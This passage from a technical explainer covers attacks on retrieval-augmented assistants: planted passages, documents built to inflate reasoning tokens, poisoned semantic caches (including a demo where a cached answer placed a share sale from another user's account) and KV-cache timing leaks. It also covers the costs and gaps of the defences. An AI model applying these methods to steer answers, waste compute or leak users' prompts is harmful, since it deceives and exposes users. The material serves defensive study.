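Suppose a wrong answer about the P40's warranty costs the pump company $200 in free repairs, and a planted passage that gets through changes the answer half the time. A miss then costs $100 on average. Wrongly removing a genuine passage leaves the question unanswered one time in five, and the employee then spends $20 worth of time finding the answer, so a false alarm costs $4 on average. A miss therefore costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/26, or about 0.038.

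If a passage has a 10% chance of being hostile, the expected cost is $10 for keeping it and $3.60 for removing it, so the filter should remove it. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is $2 for keeping it and $3.92 for removing it, so the filter should keep it.

The rule can also include a human reviewer. If a review costs $2 and is always right, it is the cheapest choice for any passage with a probability between 2% and 50%. Kumar and Sahaym include this option in their formula but not in their main tests. Human review suits documents waiting to enter the index better than live questions, since an employee won't want to wait.

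All of this requires scores that are true probabilities, and most filters don't produce them. Even one that does can be badly wrong when attacks are rarer in use than in its training data. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on candidates of which 34.3% were hostile. If only one in 10,000 of the pump company's passages is hostile, the evidence has to raise the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25, a factor of 400, to reach a true probability of 0.038. In the filter's training data, evidence that strong would produce a score of about 0.995. A company that applied the 0.038 threshold directly to the filter's scores would remove far too much harmless text.

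An attacker can also distort the filter's scores. After Kumar and Sahaym padded hostile medical passages with shuffled words, the filter's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 47 percentage points.

Kumar and Sahaym's tests of the cost-based threshold gave mixed results. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, it led to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5. In five of these, *r* was 1, so the two thresholds were identical. In the other seven, the scores were presumably so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold made no difference. The rule helped when the scores were more spread out. On legal passages padded to normal length, it cut the total weighted harm per 1,000 queries from 4,195 to 2,585. Applied to RAGuard's scores on the same passages, it cut harm from 18,460 to 3,915, but only by removing more than half of the legitimate passages.

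### Checking documents before anyone asks

Scanning documents when they enter the index spares users the delay, but it doesn't always reduce computation. On Kumar and Sahaym's processor, the perplexity filter takes about 50 milliseconds per passage, so scanning the 9.2 million Wikipedia passages in *RAGMark* would take more than five days. A filter that checks ten passages per question would take 920,000 questions to do the same amount of work, or about two and a half years at 1,000 questions a day.

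The operator could instead scan each passage the first time the system retrieves it, and save the score until the text changes. This would avoid scanning popular passages repeatedly or scanning passages that are never retrieved.

BiRD can also avoid its 20 extra searches per question by storing the similarities between all passages in advance, as Gao and colleagues suggest. For the Wikipedia corpus this would take about 85 terabytes at two bytes per pair, compared with 14 gigabytes for the index itself. Storing only the identities of each passage's 20 nearest neighbours would take less than a gigabyte. But a new document can change the neighbours of old ones, so BiRD would use out-of-date rankings until the software updated them.

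Scanning documents in advance can't catch signs that depend on the question or on the other retrieved passages. RAGDefender, GuardRAG and TrustRAG all need the whole set of retrieved passages. If a false claim is split across two passages, each may pass when scanned separately. Saved scores also go out of date whenever the filter improves.

### Running cheap filters first

A cheap filter can decide which queries need an expensive check. If *c* is the cost of the cheap filter, *f* the share of queries it flags and *e* the cost of the expensive check, the average cost is

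c + f × e

Suppose the leave-one-out test runs only when a filter flags a passage, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of benign passages. With five benign passages per query, the test runs on 23% of queries, and the generator processes an average of about 2,000 tokens per query instead of 5,300. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the average falls to about 1,260. Employees whose queries the filter flags still wait for the full test.

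This arrangement also reduces wrongful removals, because the system discards a passage only if both checks flag it. But it lets through any attack that the lightweight filter misses. After Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages, RAGuard missed 76% of them. If an attacker planted one such passage, RAGuard would trigger the leave-one-out test only 24% of the time, rising to 74% with five passages if its misses were independent. However, the leave-one-out test fails when several passages support the same false answer, so this compute-heavy test would run most often in the cases where it is least useful.

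Removing every passage that either filter flags avoids this problem and misses fewer attacks, but it also removes more legitimate passages. Two independent filters that each remove 5% of legitimate passages would together remove almost 10%.

A filter that needs little compute can also save time by leaving fewer passages to compare. Cutting ten passages to five reduces the contradiction filter's work from 45 pairs to ten, and its delay on Kumar and Sahaym's processor from 7.3 seconds to about 1.6. But any planted passage that remains is then compared with fewer honest passages that could contradict it.

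### Stopping early and checking only some queries

Kumar and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the number of leave-one-out passes, but haven't measured how much protection each one loses.

One way to reduce computation is to stop testing as soon as a passage scores well above the threshold. This saves little, because most queries retrieve no hostile passage and so run the full test. It also conflicts with batching, because when passes run at the same time, there are none left to skip. An attacker could also plant an obvious decoy to end the test before it reaches a better-hidden passage.

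Testing a random half of the passages saves work on every query. With five passages, the system would test three, and the generator would read 3,600 tokens instead of 5,300. A single hostile passage would go untested 40% of the time. Because it would remain in the index, it could go untested again whenever a later question retrieves it.

The remaining suggestion is to run the test only on queries where an error would do serious harm or the generator's confidence appears low. If 5% of the pump company's questions concern warranties, payments or safety, testing only those would bring the average down to about 1,260 tokens. But the company would have to guess correctly what attackers want. A question about holiday leave can trigger a hidden instruction to leak data, as in EchoLeak.

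A model's uncertainty is a poor trigger for the test because planted passages can make the model more confident, as Ren and colleagues found. A system that tests only low-confidence answers could miss the attacked queries and instead test difficult queries that were not attacked.

The operator could also run the test only when the context includes text from an outside website or a recently edited file. This would cover the supplier's page where someone changed "five years" to "two years", but it would miss a false document that an employee had put on the shared drive months earlier.

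The price of the extra tokens is unlikely to determine whether the leave-one-out test is worth using, whichever queries the company selects for it. The test adds 1.85 cents per question, so preventing one $200 error in about 10,800 questions would cover the cost of its tokens. If it also removed a useful passage from one question in 20, and each removal cost $4, the average loss would be 20 cents per question, about 11 times the cost of the tokens.

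## Attacks on speed, and on the caches that provide it

The cost estimates so far assume answers of ordinary length. An attacker can plant a document that leaves the answer correct but makes the model write far more text before giving it. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the operator pays for those steps as output. Unlike a jamming passage, such a document doesn't produce a refusal that users might report.

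Operators also save time by caching finished work. Attackers can exploit these caches to give other users false answers or to learn what they have asked.

### Documents that make a model work longer

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to write such documents, an attack they call CREEP. Some of the documents contain a distracting task, such as a logic puzzle that the generator supposedly has to solve first. Others contradict the genuine passages, so the generator spends tokens working out which to believe. In a third version, the researchers gave the writing model only the goal and let it choose the method. During training, each document earned

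reward = retrieved × (stealth + 0.3) × (tokens written with the document / tokens written without it)

"Retrieved" is 1 or 0. Stealth is half a point for a correct answer plus half a point for an answer with no sign of tampering.

The researchers tested CREEP on 100 questions from each of the three usual sets, with four models and five retrieved passages. The largest increase was on Natural Questions, where GPT-5 wrote an average of 13.12 times as many tokens as normal when the documents contained contradictions. That average includes the 15% of questions for which the retriever didn't return the document. On the rest, the increase was about 15-fold.

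The attack was less stealthy than its headline figures suggest. In that test, the document was retrieved and the answer stayed correct for only 64% of questions, and the output hid the tampering for only 21%. The success rate of over 90% that Liu and colleagues report is the retrieval rate in other tests. In the test with Qwen-turbo, for example, the retriever returned 92% of the documents, but the model wrote only 2.5 times as many tokens. The third version was a better compromise on GPT-5, with 7.55 times the tokens, 77% of answers correct and 68% showing no tampering. Puzzles worked poorly, partly because the retriever often failed to return documents that contained them.

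Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, put the whole contradiction in one passage. For the P40 pump, such a passage might give warranty lengths of five, four and three years under three different definitions, then cite an audit that found exactly two of the three correct. The supporting details fit only one, so the model keeps rechecking. The attacker's software rewrites the passage in different styles and keeps the version that makes the target model use the most tokens. The contradiction causes most of the increase in token use, and the style adds to it.

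They planted one passage per question for 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, another set whose questions need several documents. The retriever returned the planted passage every time. Five commercial models used 5.32 to 24.72 times as many reasoning tokens as normal. The table gives the HotpotQA results, including tests of three prompts that ask for brevity and of a filter modelled on TrustRAG.

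| Model | Normal reasoning tokens | With planted passage | Increase | With a brevity prompt | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8× | 8.5–14.6× | 5.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 4.4–5.6× | 4.0× |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 2.9–3.5× | 4.0× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 5.4–7.8× | 8.4× |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5× | 2.1–3.9× | 4.1× |

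At GPT-6 Sol's output price, the reasoning tokens for one Qwen-Plus answer would cost 56 cents instead of 2.3 cents.

Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and question set, for example from 50% to 75% with DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA. This is probably because one of the planted statements contains the right number. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement.

None of the defences brought token use back to normal. Most planted passages got through TrustRAG's filter, perhaps because its clustering often misses a single planted passage. A hard limit on reasoning tokens would cap spending, but a model that reaches the limit may not answer at all, and the planted passage would then work as a jamming attack. The limit would also stop the model from finishing some difficult questions that nobody had attacked.

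### Defences that might multiply the extra work

Some defences would make these attacks more expensive, but this is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much work the filter itself did. The leave-one-out test is the clearest example. With five retrieved passages, five of its six runs include the planted one. If each of those five runs used as many tokens as Qwen-Plus did, the reasoning for one question would cost about $2.78 at GPT-6 Sol's price.

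Contradiction checks should vary more in how much a planted passage slows them. In ReliabilityRAG, a passage that contradicts itself should slow only one of the generator's separate runs. A small classifier that compares passages in pairs takes about the same time whatever they claim. But if the operator uses a reasoning model as the judge, the planted passage could slow the four of the ten comparisons that include it. TrustRAG's second stage might also take longer, because it asks the generator to resolve conflicts.

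RobustRAG might limit the damage, because only one of its runs processes the planted passage, and the last run takes keywords as input instead of the contradictory text.

### Reusing answers to similar questions

The cheapest way to answer a question is to reuse an earlier answer. A semantic cache stores each answer with the vector of the question that produced it. When a new question *q* arrives, the software looks for a stored question *q′* that satisfies

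s(q, q′) ≥ τ

Here s is again the cosine similarity, and τ is the operator's threshold. If the software finds a match, it returns the stored answer without running the retriever or the generator.

Suppose the cache holds the answer to "How long does the warranty on the P40 pump last?" and staff then ask six more questions. The similarities in the table are invented.

| New question | Similarity | Would the stored answer be right? |
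|---|---|---|
| What is the P40's warranty period? | 0.95 | yes |
| How long does the warranty on the P45 pump last? | 0.92 | no |
| For how many years is the P40 under warranty? | 0.90 | yes |
| If our P40 breaks, how long are we covered? | 0.83 | yes |
| Does the P40 warranty cover seawater damage? | 0.81 | no |
| How much does a P40 cost? | 0.66 | no |

At a threshold of 0.94, the cache answers one question, correctly. At 0.88 it answers three, one of them wrongly, because it fails to distinguish the P45 from the P40. At 0.80 it answers five, which saves five generator passes, but two of the answers are wrong. No threshold in this example accepts all three suitable questions without also accepting unsuitable ones.

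Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a lower limit on this kind of error:

share of reused answers that are wrong ≥ 1 − c/h

Here, *h* is the share of questions the cache answers, and *c* is the share for which the stored answer would be right. In the example, *c* is 3/6. At a threshold of 0.80, *h* is 5/6 and the limit is 40%, which matches the two wrong answers out of five. At 0.88, the limit is zero, although one of the three reused answers is wrong. A very loose threshold must therefore cause errors, but a limit of zero doesn't mean that a moderate threshold is safe.

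A cache hit skips retrieval, so it also skips the access checks and the filters on retrieved text unless the operator repeats them. If the pump company deletes a false warranty page, answers based on that page can stay in the cache until they expire.

### CacheAttack: creating a false match

An attacker who shares a semantic cache with other users can create a false match on purpose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed CacheAttack, in which the attacker sends the system a malicious request followed by extra tokens that move the request's vector close to that of a question the attacker expects someone else to ask. The system stores its own answer to the malicious request, so the attacker never edits the cache directly. When the other user asks the expected question, the system returns the stored answer.

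Software finds the extra tokens by searching for those that minimise

(1 − similarity to the expected question) + λ × perplexity

The second term makes the request look less like gibberish, and λ sets how much that matters.

One version of the attack tests each candidate on the target system and must wait for the previous cache entry to expire before trying again. The other does most of its testing on a stand-in embedding model. The expected questions were 50 queries from Natural Questions. In the open-source program GPTCache, the first version matched the expected question 86.9% of the time and the second 83.1%. The first version matched it 80.6% of the time on Amazon's Bedrock service and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure. When the stand-in differed from the target's embedding model, the match rate ranged from 50% to 87%.

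A stored answer can include an action. In one demonstration, an attacker got a financial assistant to store an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked for advice based on market news, the assistant reused the answer and placed the order from that user's account.

Adding a secret string to every question before embedding it lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) explains that secret strings prevent matches in a cache that requires identical text, but don't reliably separate similar questions in a semantic cache. Giving each user a separate cache would stop the attack from reaching anyone else, but users would no longer benefit from one another's questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this loss.

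### LaCache: checking the start of the answer

*LaCache* tests the stored answer as well as the question. When a question matches, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the software compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored one. It reuses the stored answer only if

s(q, q′) ≥ 0.80 and s(new beginning, stored beginning) ≥ 0.70

These thresholds are for the main test in *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The idea is that an attacker can freely optimise the wording of a request but has less control over how the model's answer begins.

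In that test, CacheAttack's match rate fell from 80% to zero, and the cache still reused answers for 93% of harmless rephrased questions. A perplexity filter reduced the attack's match rate only to 65%. LaCache let through 14% of attempts at another attack, which used background text to make the model's answer resemble a genuine one.

The check runs only after a question has matched. It took 68.6 milliseconds on two Nvidia H100 graphics cards, or 50.0 milliseconds with an extra model of 0.8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73–97% of the savings from an unprotected cache, depending on how often questions match and how long the answers are.

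The test didn't include retrieval, so the savings would probably be smaller in a RAG system, which has to fetch and read passages before it can write even 20 reliable tokens. In the *RAGMark* system, fetching and reading take about 356 of the 560 milliseconds for a whole query, so a cache hit would avoid less than half of the wait.

An attacker can also ask the model to give the correct answer first and put the malicious text after it, beyond the 20 tokens that LaCache checks. This succeeded in 17% of attempts. Liang and colleagues note that the malicious text often contradicted the correct answer, which makes it less convincing. But a malicious link could follow a correct answer without contradicting it, so the user wouldn't have that protection.

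Small factual changes are a more serious weakness. Liang and colleagues compared the genuine answer about Australia's capital with a false one that named Sydney, and found a similarity of 0.824. A false boiling point for water scored 0.827. LaCache would have accepted both false answers, because its threshold is 0.70. A threshold of 0.90 would reject them, but it would also reject many suitable answers, because harmless rephrased questions scored only 0.870 on average. LaCache would probably also accept an answer about the P40's warranty that had been changed from "five years" to "two years".

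### What response times reveal

Operators can also reuse part of the model's computation without reusing an answer. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for every token. A server can store these in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. In Addagada's test of a seven-billion-parameter model with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the cache cut the wait for the first token from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8.

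An attacker can use that difference to learn what other customers have sent. The attacker sends a prompt with a guessed opening, and a fast response suggests that someone else has recently used the same text. Guessing free text is impractical when the server stores it in blocks of 16 tokens, because there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But many business prompts follow a known template. Addagada points out that if only an account number is unknown, the attacker can check a particular number with one request.

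An earlier audit found that 7 of 17 commercial services shared caches between users. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers have since limited sharing to a single account. This separates the pump company's cache from those of other companies. Its employees could still share a cache if the assistant sends all their questions through one account, and so could the customers of a firm that resells access to a model. Some services also report how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker may not need to measure response times.

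### Timing attacks on retrieved passages

RAG systems seem to block this attack because each prompt usually starts with something private, such as the user's profile or earlier conversation. If the attacker gets one early token wrong, an ordinary cache can't reuse anything after it. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a timing difference of 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker knew the opening of the prompt, but only 0.06 milliseconds when the attacker didn't, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

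The same property makes ordinary caches inefficient for RAG, so newer software such as LMCache can reuse a passage wherever it appears in a prompt, recomputing a small part where the passage joins the new text. Sun and colleagues found that this makes the attack possible again.

With contexts of 16,000 tokens, the first token arrived after an average of 7,656 milliseconds if the cache held the document and 8,120 milliseconds if it didn't. An attacker could try to learn from this difference whether another customer had retrieved a particular document. This would be hard with one request, because the difference is only about 6% and the times are averages of 30 measurements. Repeating the request doesn't solve this, because the first attempt puts the document in the cache, as Sun and Xiao point out for ordinary caches.

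The researchers' full attack, SpliceLeak, tries to recover the private text in front of a shared passage. Its first stage estimates the text's length from the response time, which follows roughly

time = constant + 38.6 ms × (full blocks of 256 tokens) + 0.13 ms × (remaining tokens)

The second stage recovers the text backwards, one token at a time. The attacker fills the space with padding and guesses the token just before the shared passage. A correct guess needs less recomputation, so the response arrives about 104 milliseconds sooner.

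SpliceLeak recovered all ten tokens in each of 65 tests, using 63 requests per token. However, it chose each token from 21 candidates that always included the right one. The result shows that the timing signal is reliable, not that an attacker could recover arbitrary private text. A more realistic target is a known template with a few likely values, such as common diseases, for which the attack needed only about 21 requests per value.

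The second stage also needs the exact length, but Sun and colleagues report that the estimate is accurate only to within about 30 tokens. To recover the first token, an attacker might have to try as many as 61 lengths, which would take about 3,800 requests. The passage also has to stay in the cache throughout.

### What it costs to keep customers apart

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. The server then has to process a popular public document once for every customer who retrieves it. Sun and colleagues recommend this option but don't measure its overhead.

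Measurements of how much throughput ordinary caches lose to isolation vary widely. In Sun and Xiao's tests, separating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sharing only text judged safe achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter isolation. The loss depends on how much text customers have in common, which could be a lot if they all search the same legal or medical library.

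Addagada suggests sharing the cache only up to the point where private text begins. He estimates that this would keep 93% of the benefit for a prompt with a 2,000-token shared opening and 119 private tokens. The approach fits RAG less well, because customers can't share the cache for retrieved passages that come after the user's profile. Putting the passages before the profile would allow sharing, but response times could still reveal which ones somebody else had retrieved.

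Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's defence, keeps one shared cache but delays any response that reuses another customer's stored work until it would have been ready without that work. The server still saves the computation, but the user doesn't get a faster response. Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing and added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile wait for the first token. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, an attacker's ability to detect a cache hit fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The defence covers prompts that share the same opening, but not passages reused in the middle of a prompt.

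For those passages, Sun and colleagues propose padding private text to a whole number of blocks and always doing the maximum recomputation where the texts join. In their tests, this removed the time difference that SpliceLeak relies on. Responses that had taken 42 milliseconds now took 182–193 milliseconds, about as long as responses to wrong guesses. They report that the padding adds less than 5 milliseconds, but they measured this with 16-token blocks, which need an average of 7.5 tokens of padding. The 256-token blocks used to measure the length signal would need an average of about 128 tokens.
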